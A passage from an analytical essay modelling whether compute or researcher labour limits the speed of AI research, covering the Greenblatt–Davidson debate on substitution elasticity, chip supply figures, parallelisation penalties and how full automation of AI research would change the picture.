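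The table shows what would happen in each situation if one input changed by 10 per cent and the other stayed the same. It assumes constant returns to scale and the strictest form of scarcity, in which more of the plentiful input adds nothing.

| Situation | 10% more compute | 10% less compute | 10% more researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute than research can use | no change | no change | 10% faster |
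| Too little compute | 10% faster | 10% slower | no change |
| Balance, each input can partly replace the other | 5% faster | 5% slower | 5% faster |
| Balance, neither input can replace the other | no change | 10% slower | no change |

If compute and researchers cannot replace each other, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, a small increase in compute does nothing, just as it would under saturation. Cutting compute would distinguish the two cases, because it would slow research only in the first. Adding researchers would also distinguish them, because it would speed up research only under saturation. A company that saw no gain from adding chips and decided it could safely give some up might find its research slowing at once.

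Changes of this size are also very hard to detect. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year, so research that went 5 per cent faster would raise it by an extra 0.7 points in a year. That is less than the 2-point gap that Epoch AI reported between the top two models on the index in September 2026.

### One slow researcher and an abacus

With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, the CES formula implies that unlimited research labour would make AI progress at most 5.7 times as fast as it is today. Ryan Greenblatt objected that the same calculation would give the same limit in a very different world. He imagines one with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. If Bob took his own world as the starting point and gave the inputs equal weights, he would calculate that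 billions of superhuman researchers could speed up his work only 5.7 times. Yet real AI companies progress far more than 5.7 times as fast as Bob would.

The argument also applies to compute. Suppose a company has today's researchers, but its only computer is a man with an abacus who performs one operation every ten seconds. The argument implies that replacing him with machines that perform 10^15 operations a second would speed up the company's research at most 5.7 times.

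Bob's mistake is giving compute and labour equal weights. The weight on compute is the compute exponent at the starting point, and when ρ is negative, the exponent changes along the curve. Suppose equal weights are correct for a real company with 1,000 researchers, which has 10,000 times Bob's labour. On the same curve, Bob's compute exponent is only about 0.02, and unlimited labour would make him about 10,600 times as fast, so he already has far more compute than he can use.

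Today's AI companies could be making a milder version of Bob's mistake. If ρ is −0.4, ten times the compute makes research only 1.4 times as fast when the weight on compute is 0.2, but 5.2 times as fast when the weight is 0.8. We can't work out the correct weight from the formula.

Greenblatt was criticising Tom Davidson's use of the formula, and Davidson replied that equal weights were a reasonable choice. He argued that neither researchers nor compute can be close to worthless, because AI companies pay top researchers very high salaries and those researchers keep asking for more compute. In the extreme cases, Bob would have no reason to pay for more chips, and the company with the abacus would gain nothing by hiring. This is a good answer to those cases, but salaries and requests show only that both exponents are above zero, and they are about as consistent with an exponent of 0.2 as with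 0.5.

Greenblatt also considered a less extreme company with OpenAI's resources. Its staff are aliens who think ten times more slowly, and the best of them is only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guesses that this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If he is right, it would be surprising for the gains from faster and better researchers to stop exactly at the level of OpenAI's current staff.

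Davidson answered that someone who believes in a low ceiling could say that the aliens have more chips than they can write experiments for, so compute is saturated in their world but not in ours. But he found this hard to believe. The aliens could still use extra chips to search automatically through many model designs, or to run every experiment at full size. Evolution produced intelligence with hardly any thinking, by trying enormous numbers of variants. These examples are a reason to doubt that the compute exponent in AI research ever falls to exactly zero, though it could become very small.

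### Thirteen years of uneven growth

Greenblatt's other argument is historical. He estimates that in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the current boom in neural networks, the compute available for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude and the number of people doing comparable research grew by three or four. Adjusted for the quality of the researchers and the losses from working in parallel, labour grew by perhaps two orders of magnitude.

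If compute and labour were poor substitutes, such uneven growth should have turned one of them into a severe bottleneck. In the CES formula, the compute exponent e depends on the ratio of the inputs:

e / (1 − e) = [a / (1 − a)] × (C / L)^ρ

If compute grew by eight orders of magnitude and labour by three, the ratio C / L rose 100,000-fold. The table shows what this implies if the two inputs were balanced at either the start or the end of the period.

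| ρ | Exponent in 2012, if it was 0.5 in 2025 | Exponent in 2025, if it was 0.5 in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| −0.2 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| −0.1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If ρ has the factory value of −0.4, a balance between compute and researchers in 2025 means that unlimited researchers would have sped up the research of 2012 by only 2.5 per cent, which Greenblatt doubts. A balance in 2012 means that research in 2025 was almost saturated with compute. If the balance fell somewhere in the middle, compute was a severe bottleneck at the start of the period and more compute was nearly useless at the end. A ρ close to zero avoids the problem.

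The same logic applies over shorter periods. Greenblatt estimates that AI companies had about a hundred times less compute three or four years earlier, and thinks more researchers would clearly have helped even then. If the inputs were balanced then, ρ is −0.4, and we ignore the growth in staff, the compute added since would let unlimited labour multiply today's speed about 145 times. The low ceiling would therefore have disappeared within a few years.

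Davidson found this argument a compelling objection to the simple formula and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2. He thinks the argument is weaker if the input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. He guesses that this number has stayed roughly constant or fallen a little over the past decade, while effective labour has grown about tenfold. With a ρ of −0.4, the compute exponent would then have risen from 0.28 to 0.5, or from 0.5 to 0.72. On this version of the formula, compute has become scarcer over time, so one would not expect saturation.

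So the history rules out little until we know how large a useful experiment must be. It makes it hard to believe that raw compute and labour are poor substitutes. But if experiments must grow with the largest training runs, compute and labour could still be poor substitutes, and compute is then more likely than people to be in short supply.

Greenblatt suggests that one could also keep a low ceiling on the gains from labour by dropping the formula's symmetry between labour and compute. More compute might always speed up research, while the gains from labour level off once every experiment is as well designed as it can be. In that case, research could never be saturated with compute. But if companies kept expanding both inputs together, additional researchers would eventually add nothing. Greenblatt finds this somewhat crazy, but Davidson doesn't.

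### Experiments per day

Davidson also raised the possibility that time is the limit, because a team can complete only so many experiments in a day when each one depends on the last. Greenblatt's history would not count against this, because it concerns quantities of compute and labour, and a company can have plenty of both and still have to wait. Davidson sketched it with a formula, in which L is labour and E is the number of experiments:

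progress per week = log(1000 + L^0.5 × E^0.5)

The formula gives log(1000), or 6.9, even with no labour and no experiments, so one has to subtract that amount. Progress then rises almost in proportion to L^0.5 × E^0.5 while that product is well below 1,000, and more slowly above it. Ten times the experiments make progress 2.9 times as fast if the product is 100 today, 2.1 times if it is 1,000, and only 1.25 times if it is 100,000. This curve has the same weakness as Bob's, which is that its prediction depends on where we are on it.

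Davidson doesn't accept the argument himself. Applied to other sciences, the formula implies that expanding research eventually becomes useless, and he says this has never happened in practice. The formula also underestimates how much researchers could improve and speed up their experiments. And one has to choose the constant of 1,000 carefully, so that replacing the slow aliens with OpenAI's staff helps a great deal but replacing OpenAI's staff with superhuman researchers helps very little.

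OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Researchers had therefore not reached a fixed limit on how many experiments each could run. OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly and that coding agents came into wide use, so either could explain the rise.

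But this is not a good test of Davidson's suggestion, because a researcher who runs 20 experiments side by side instead of ten doubles the number of experiments without shortening the chain of experiments that depend on one another. A proper test would measure how long it takes to get from an idea to a result and then to the next idea, which OpenAI does not report.

Extra chips can also shorten a chain of experiments, up to a point, because a training run finishes sooner on more chips. A company limited mainly by waiting for results would give each important experiment many chips and accept some waste. If companies instead divide their chips among as many experiments as possible, waiting is probably not their main problem.

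### Buying more chips

A company that had all the compute its researchers could use would be expected to stop buying more for them, but the leading companies are still buying. Epoch AI estimates, from the electrical capacity of the data centres OpenAI uses, that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the xAI-built data centre Colossus 1 and part of its successor.

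Customer demand explains much of this. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies were spending record amounts and still did not have enough compute to meet demand. A company facing such demand would keep buying chips even if its researchers could not use any more.

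But research compute has been growing too. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products and half for research and development, which includes training. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million *H100-equivalents*, meaning the computing power of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. Half of that is about 870,000 for research and development. A year earlier, OpenAI had 386,000 and spent nearly three quarters of its compute budget on research and development, which suggests about 280,000. So the compute for research and development roughly tripled in a year. Final training runs may have taken part of the increase, but they were a small share of the total in 2024.

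This is evidence against complete saturation, but the compute exponent could still be low. OpenAI was projected to spend $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, so one per cent more would have cost about $90 million. Suppose one per cent faster progress was worth $1 billion a year to OpenAI, because the company with the best model can charge more for it. Buying more compute would then pay if the exponent was above 0.09. At that exponent, ten times the compute would make progress only 1.2 times as fast.

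Spending also responds slowly to changes in how much compute a company needs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts and keeps the chips for several years. If its researchers reached saturation tomorrow, its spending would probably not reflect that for some time.

### Rationing and queues

Researchers complain of a shortage even at Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads an AI research group there, told Fortune (2026) that his teams want more chips and that getting them has become one of his main jobs. When he asks Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for more, Huang may tell him they have already been sold.

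Nvidia's researchers are short of chips because customers pay well for them. The shortage shows that the chips are worth more to Nvidia when sold than when used for research, but not how much that research would be worth. Catanzaro also said that his team uses AI very deeply and mainly complains about wanting "higher limits", which sounds at least partly like a limit on the use of AI assistants. If so, some of the missing compute would replace research labour rather than run experiments.

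OpenAI has similar conflicts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard to invest in research. Researchers need to apply to top executives for resources, according to *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. In the same article, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, says that foundational research still accounts for "the majority of our compute and investment". That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's roughly even split for 2025, so Chen may be counting differently or describing another period.

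One well-documented case of a company rationing compute internally involves OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. In 2023, OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that amount and had to rely on the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. If OpenAI had had spare chips, it could have kept the promise without taking any from other work. It therefore probably had other valuable uses for the chips, but these could have been products, final training runs or other research. OpenAI's leaders may also have cared less about this team's work than about the rest.

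Requests and queues are also weak evidence because teams usually don't pay for the compute they ask for, so a researcher gains by requesting chips for any experiment with some chance of success. Queues can therefore form even when most of the waiting jobs would add very little. To learn the value of more compute, one would need to know what the least promising approved experiments contributed and what the best rejected ones would have contributed.

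### Idle chips

Whether chips sit idle is an unreliable guide to whether there is enough compute. Denain and Wu note that experiments leave chips idle more often than final training runs do. Some of that idle time, however, comes from a shortage of labour, since more engineers could find bugs sooner. Companies may also keep chips free on purpose, for example for a large training run that is about to begin.

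A chip can also be fully booked and still do only a fraction of the work it could. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training runs reach between 15 and 35 per cent of a chip's theoretical maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Better engineering could therefore get more out of the same hardware, but low utilisation does not mean that researchers have run out of experiments.

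Full use is equally ambiguous, because researchers can always find something to run. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by about 2 per cent.

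OpenAI concludes that compute remains valuable and flexible under new restrictions. The figures show that researchers had other uses for the chips, but not how valuable those uses were, because OpenAI counted the chips that teams occupied and not what the teams learned. The chips would have been just as busy if the replacement experiments had been worth almost nothing. The restriction also applied to only one model and left the chips available, so it wasn't a general cut in compute. Trials that add or remove compute would give clearer evidence.

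### Pay and engineering

How companies assign their staff might also show which input is scarce, but this evidence is hard to interpret. A company that is short of compute has reason to move people from inventing new methods to engineering, because engineers can reduce the compute each experiment needs. The same move makes sense if chips are plentiful and researchers can't set up experiments fast enough, since engineers can also build tools that launch and monitor experiments automatically. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the engineers do, and even then much of their work serves both purposes. For example, faster code saves compute and also shortens the wait for results.

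Greenblatt has the impression that AI companies value fast, skilled engineers about as much as traditional research scientists. This suggests that running experiments is at least as much of a bottleneck to progress as thinking of them. But engineers also build products and make models cheaper to run for customers, so demand for them would be high even if research needed few.

OpenAI's data on coding agents are ambiguous in the same way. In 2026, attendance fell at regular sessions that several teams held to help researchers fix failing experiments. One team stopped holding sessions and moved on to improving other systems. These changes could mean that engineering is becoming less of a limit, leaving compute or good ideas as the scarcer input, or only that the agents became good at this kind of help. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks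 diminish.

Researchers' pay is a better sign that labour still matters. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), when Meta built up its AI laboratory in 2025, it offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". This suggests that both inputs were scarce. But a company may also pay a famous researcher more because the name impresses investors, and a researcher may want many chips because they bring status and credit. These motives affect pay and requests for chips without changing how much either input speeds up research.

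### Could one lab's research get ten times more?

Even if ten times the experiment compute would help, a company might not be able to get it by moving chips from other uses. If OpenAI stopped serving customers entirely, it would only double its compute for research and development. At an exponent of 0.5, that would make research 1.4 times as fast, and OpenAI would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

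Anthropic could gain less. According to Epoch AI, it spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, so redirecting everything to research would have multiplied the first figure by about 1.7. Epoch AI also estimates that about a tenth of this compute ran Claude on cloud partners' services, where Anthropic may be unable to reassign the chips to research.

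A company that buys no more chips can increase one use of them tenfold only if that use takes up a tenth of them or less. Research as a whole takes up far more than a tenth at OpenAI and Anthropic. A single team or project often takes up less, so a company can often give one team ten times the compute.

Google comes closest to having enough chips for a tenfold increase in its research compute. Epoch AI estimates that it owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, of which perhaps 4 million were running at the end of 2025. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million of them for research and for running its models. If half of those went to research and development, giving DeepMind every running chip would multiply its research compute by about five. The increase would be tenfold only if DeepMind's research used 400,000 or fewer. To free those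 chips, Google would have to shut down its cloud business, which uses about half of its machine-learning compute, and the systems that choose its advertisements.

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were in operation, assuming installation takes three months. The next table compares several pools of chips with the roughly 870,000 that OpenAI used for research and development.

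| Chips available to OpenAI's research | H100-equivalents | Multiple of its research and development compute |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's own | 1.7 million | 2 |
| All that the five largest AI developers used | 6.1 million | 7 |
| Half of those running in the world | 8 million | 9 |
| All of those running in the world | 16 million | 18 |

Giving OpenAI ten times the compute would take about 8.7 million chips, more than half of those in operation. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and OpenAI would need nearly three quarters of them. These estimates are rough, especially for laboratories inside larger companies. DeepMind's range, for example, is 1 million to 2.5 million. The estimates also measure chips' theoretical performance, and chips spread over many small data centres would be less useful for large experiments than the totals suggest. If OpenAI's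 experiments took only half of its research and development compute, increasing them tenfold would still require about a quarter of the world's running chips.

For smaller developers, getting ten times the compute is mostly a question of money. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute over a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Ten times those amounts is $1.4 billion and $2.2 billion, each less than half of what OpenAI spent on it in 2024. American export controls also make the best chips hard for these two companies to buy. A smaller developer could therefore have too little compute even if the world has plenty.

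The largest laboratories' compute has so far grown faster than the industry's. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80 per cent within five years, and after that their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world's total grew at the same rate, a laboratory with a constant share of it would need about two and a half years to get ten times its present compute.

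## Do twice the people and twice the compute give twice the speed?

When a company doubles both its researchers and its chips, neither becomes scarcer relative to the other, so it doesn't matter how easily one can replace the other. The speedup depends on how well the company can divide research into pieces and work on them at the same time.

According to the *replication argument*, doubling both the people and the compute should double the speed of research. A carmaker that builds a second factory, with the same machines and equally good workers, can make twice as many cars. Similarly, a second AI laboratory with matching staff and chips could do everything the first one does, so the two together should produce twice as much.

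The argument that doubling the inputs doubles the output holds for cars because cars are *rival* goods. One person's use of a car leaves less of it for others, so a second car is worth having. Ideas are *nonrival*, as the economist Charles Jones explains, because any number of people can use the same algorithm at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that the argument therefore fails for research. If a second laboratory repeats the first one's work, its copies of the discoveries are nearly worthless.

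### What a second laboratory adds

Two laboratories would make some of the same discoveries. Suppose that 100 improvements could be found, and that each laboratory finds 50 of them in a year, more or less at random. The first laboratory will also have found about 25 of the second's 50, so together they find about 75, or 1.5 times as many as one laboratory alone. If each finds only 10, they overlap on about one and together find about 19, or 1.9 times as many. Duplication therefore reduces the total only slightly when there are far more good ideas than anyone has time to try. Real laboratories probably overlap more, because researchers with similar training tend to try the same promising ideas first.

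These totals also assume that the laboratories share what they find, but competing AI companies keep many of their methods secret. In the first example, two laboratories that shared nothing would have 50 improvements each, and neither could build a better model than a single laboratory could, except by luck.

A single company that doubles in size can share its results internally and give its teams different projects, but it then has to coordinate those teams. According to Trammell, the researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread themselves across the promising directions and combine what they find.

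Some of the work also has to happen in order. Two laboratories can't finish a three-month training run in six weeks. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

A company can't avoid these rounds by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Even if each parameter in a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store or test.

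Better tools can reduce the waiting. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the robot engineers test many changes side by side, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more compute. Trammell calls such tools *parallelisation technology*. More efficient software may also help by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that this could make training runs and experiments progressively shorter. But these improvements come from research, and a company doesn't get them just by doubling its staff and chips.

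### The growth equation

Economists summarise these losses in an equation for research speed:

research speed = k × R^λ / A^β

Whitfill and colleagues used this equation in their forecast, with compute as the only input. Here R, the research input, combines people and compute, A is software efficiency and k is a constant. A lower λ (lambda) means a larger parallelisation penalty, and a higher β (beta) means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

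Doubling both people and compute doubles R, which at first multiplies research speed by 2^λ. That factor is 2 if λ is 1, about 1.6 if λ is 0.7, and about 1.4 if λ is 0.5.

The penalty also reduces the speedup from adding only compute. If R is a Cobb-Douglas function in which compute has two thirds of the weight, ten times the compute gives 4.6 times the speed when λ is 1 but only 2.9 times when λ is 0.7.

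Many growth models of the early 1990s left out β. In those models, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubled the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this contradicts the record of industrialised countries, and proposed a model in which long-run growth depends on factors such as the growth rate of the population, not its size.

Computer chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity has not grown any faster.

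This doesn't show that λ is close to zero, because the chip industry's research effort grew over more than 40 years, and by the end researchers were working on much harder problems than in 1971. Eighteen times as many researchers in 1971 might have sped up progress a great deal. Yudkowsky's inference from Intel's hiring has the same problem, because Intel's research effort grew enormously but the growth went into keeping up the old pace.

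### What are λ and β?

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so β accounts for the whole decline in what each researcher achieves. In their 2017 working paper, β is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the American economy. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7 per cent a year, but β is low because chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year, and 7 divided by 35 is 0.2.

The paper gives several reasons for choosing a λ of 1. It measures research effort as spending divided by the pay of skilled workers, so less able recruits, who are paid less, already count for less. A lower λ would also change only the size of the decline. Duplication may matter less when research grows gradually than when it doubles within a year. Economists have also not agreed on a value. Bloom and colleagues mention that Michael Kremer has even considered a λ above 1, because researchers may benefit from being part of a larger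 network.

These reasons are less convincing for AI companies. A company that doubles its headcount may have to hire less able people, and a model that only counts people doesn't include that loss. Leading companies have also grown their staff two- to threefold a year, so the penalty for sudden growth applies to them.

Others have chosen lower values of λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for the whole economy. For AI software, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses 0.4. The last two columns of the table show what each pair of values implies if both people and compute double.

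| Source | Subject | λ | β | Initial speedup | Lasting gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | American economy | 1 | 3.4 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| Bloom and colleagues | computer chips | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 32 times |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | whole economy | 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| Forethought | AI software | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 5.3 times |
| *GATE* | AI software | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.3 | 2.4 times |

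The values of λ for AI are mostly judgements, but some of the evidence in earlier sections also points to a low value. In the computer vision study by Besiroglu and colleagues, the exponents on compute and skill add up to between 0.43 and 0.48, so doubling both would give a speedup of 1.3 to 1.4 times. Ryan Greenblatt adjusted for quality and parallel work by counting an increase of three or four orders of magnitude in researchers as about two, which corresponds to an exponent between 0.5 and 0.67. But skill is not the same as headcount, and Greenblatt's figure is a rough guess.

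The speedup also depends on whether the penalty applies to compute. Forethought's main equation applies it to people and compute together, so doubling both makes research 2^0.6, or 1.5, times as fast. In a simpler calculation, Forethought applies the penalty only to the number of researchers. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the researchers then multiplies the speed by 2^0.3 and doubling the compute multiplies it by 2^0.5, which makes research 1.7 times as fast. The main equation seems more realistic, because experiments can duplicate one another just as researchers' work can.

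### Why growth data don't reveal the penalty

Growth data can't separate λ from β, because in the long run software efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues divide the first growth rate by the second to calculate λ/β, which they call the return to research. The estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI fits a λ of 1 and a β of 1.05 as well as it fits a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.53. Doubling people and compute would immediately double the speed if λ is 1, but would raise it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5.

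Even the ratio is uncertain. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the data are best for Stockfish, a chess program, whose ratio is estimated at 0.825. The 90 per cent intervals for other fields are much wider, running from 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and from 0.5 to 3.7 for reinforcement learning. Even for chess, the study could not correct for the possibility that faster progress attracts more work on the program, and it warns that dividing growth rates probably gives too high a ratio.

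### How long does the extra speed last?

If a company's people and compute are growing steadily and it doubles both once on top of that growth, the extra speed fades, as it does after a tenfold increase in experiments. Software efficiency ends up 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been. A^β is then 2^λ times as high, which exactly cancels the effect of the extra inputs, so research returns to its old speed, though the company keeps the extra efficiency.

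The OpenAI estimates show how quickly this could happen. Research input grew 3.2-fold a year and software efficiency threefold. After t years, the equation gives a speed, relative to what it would have been without the doubling, of

2^λ / [2^λ − (2^λ − 1) × e^(−λnt)],

where n, the growth rate of research input, is the logarithm of 3.2, or 1.16.

| λ | Speed at first | Speed after one year | Speed after three years | Gain in efficiency after one year | Lasting gain |
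|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.03 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |

After one year, research is about 1.2 times as fast for all three values of λ, so we would learn almost nothing about the penalty by measuring the speed only then. Measurements from the first few months would be much more informative, but a company may need those months to train its new staff and install its chips.

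At threefold growth a year, a lasting gain of 1.9 times is worth about seven months of progress. Research input that grows 3.2-fold a year also doubles in about seven months, so a company that doubles its research input now has in effect reached its future size seven months early. In the long run it is seven months ahead, but that lead takes longer to build up with a lower λ.

Forethought's values give a lasting gain of 5.3 times, which is much larger mostly because Forethought uses a different unit. It counts software as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI, and assumes this has recently happened every three months. At that rate, a 5.3-fold gain also takes about seven months.

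To stay at twice its old speed, a company would have to double the growth rate of its inputs, not just their level. If its research input was growing 3.2-fold a year, that input would have to grow about tenfold a year instead. If inputs stopped growing, research would keep slowing down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likewise argues that a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth in this kind of model.

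### Could doubling everything more than double the speed?

A company with twice the chips can run larger experiments as well as more of them. Some methods show their value only in large models, so larger experiments can reveal improvements that no number of small ones would. A strong enough effect could outweigh the parallelisation penalty. With a λ of 0.7, larger experiments would have to make research another 23 per cent faster for the total speedup to reach 2.

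Forethought offers some evidence on how large the effect is. OpenAI looked at the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI found that it doubled every 9 months. Forethought uses the difference to adjust for methods that work only on newer, larger hardware. Researchers could find these methods easily because nobody had worked at that scale before.

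If training compute grew about fourfold a year over that period, the difference means that efficiency rose a little over 20 per cent with each doubling of compute. The comparison of transformers with LSTMs gives a similar figure, about 27 per cent. Both figures are rough, and the two image-recognition estimates may differ for other reasons.

But a one-off doubling of compute brings this gain only once, because after researchers find the methods that work at the new scale, they need a further increase in scale to find more. The gain could still make returns look more than proportional in the first year. With a λ of 0.7, the doubling would make software 1.5 times as efficient after a year as it would otherwise have been. An extra 20 per cent from this gain would raise that to 1.8 times, more than the 1.6 times for a λ of 1. The 1.8 figure is an upper limit, since a company that makes all its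 experiments twice as large can't also run twice as many.

### Friction among many workers

*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on Interconnects, argues that the losses from parallel work are large and will grow. Lambert says a researcher gains a lot by handing tasks to three or four AI agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. The agents are also very similar, so they tend to suggest the same solutions. He expects the final limits to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take.

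Part of this argument doesn't apply when a company doubles everything. The researcher with 300 agents is still only one supervisor, whereas a company that doubles its staff also doubles its supervisors. But it can't as easily double its leadership or its few best researchers. Lambert adds that leaders will always have to decide which projects get resources, which he considers a real but not very large source of friction. The similarity of the agents is a more serious problem, because twice as many agents would repeat even more of one another's work. Trammell agrees that today's AI systems are too similar, and says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects later systems to be more varied.

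Lambert illustrates the limit with *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer design. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among workers, then n times as many workers finish the job

1 / [s + (1 − s) / n]

times as fast. If a quarter of research is sequential, doubling the inputs gives 1.6 times the speed, almost the same as a λ of 0.7. But ten times the inputs give only 3.1 times the speed, compared with 5 times for a constant λ of 0.7, and no increase can give more than 4 times. A λ estimated from a doubling could therefore be much too optimistic for a tenfold increase.

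Trammell makes a similar objection to the growth equation, in which enough inputs can make research arbitrarily fast. With a λ of 0.6, a millionfold increase in people and compute would make research about 4,000 times faster, fitting a decade of progress into less than a day. He proposes that tools for parallel work set a ceiling on how much input researchers can use productively at one time. He thinks a lack of inputs has so far usually held research back more than this ceiling has. If he is right, the ceiling should matter little when a company only doubles its people and compute.

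## What changes when compute also runs the researchers?

A company that wants more human researchers has to find and hire them, then wait while they learn the work. If its researchers are AI systems, it can start more copies as soon as it has chips to run them on. Compute then supplies both research labour and experiments, so a company with ten times the compute gets close to ten times as much of each.

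Ryan Greenblatt's estimates suggest that algorithmic progress depends much more on compute once AI systems do all the research. With human researchers, he expects that cutting compute to a fifth would halve the speed of progress. With AI researchers, he expects the same cut to make progress about 3.5 times slower. That corresponds to a compute exponent of 0.78, so ten times the compute would make research 6 times as fast, compared with about 3 times for human researchers.

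Both figures are one person's guesses, but the production function supports the direction of the change. Full automation removes the diminishing returns that come from a fixed number of people, but the parallelisation penalty remains. If people and compute together have an exponent of 0.6 because of this penalty, as Forethought assumes, ten times the compute makes fully automated research 4 times as fast. With the exponent of 0.4 in *GATE*, it is only 2.5 times as fast, a smaller speedup than Greenblatt expects human researchers to get from ten times the compute today.

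An estimate of how much losing compute would slow progress is also a safer guide here to how much gaining compute would speed it up, because a fully automated laboratory can scale the number of AI researchers and experiments up or down together.

### Dividing the chips

A chip that runs an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time, so the company has to divide its compute. Suppose it uses a share s for experiments and the rest for researchers. With a Cobb-Douglas formula, its research effort is

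R = (s × C)^a × [q × (1 − s) × C]^(1 − a),

where C is total compute, a is the weight on experiments and q is the amount of research labour that one unit of compute supplies. The two exponents on C add up to 1, so ten times the compute gives ten times the research effort for any fixed split. The parallelisation penalty then determines how much faster research goes.

The company gets the most research when s equals a. With equal weights, it should use half its compute for experiments and half for researchers. A moderate error in this split reduces research effort only slightly. If the company gave experiments a quarter of the compute, research effort would be 13 per cent below the best possible, but if it gave them a tenth, research effort would be 40 per cent below.

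Better software raises q by letting the same chips run more AI researchers. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the best split of chips between researchers and experiments stays the same. If labour and experiments are complements, the company should move chips to experiments as researchers need less compute. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, a hundredfold rise in q raises the best share of chips for experiments from 50 to 79 per cent, and research effort rises about fivefold, compared with tenfold in the Cobb-Douglas case. A fully automated company could therefore have a severe compute bottleneck and still use most of its chips for experiments.

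Companies already face this choice on a smaller scale. If the inference that OpenAI's researchers use kept doubling every month, it would soon take chips from experiments or other uses, however much the agents helped.

### When AI systems can do only some of the work

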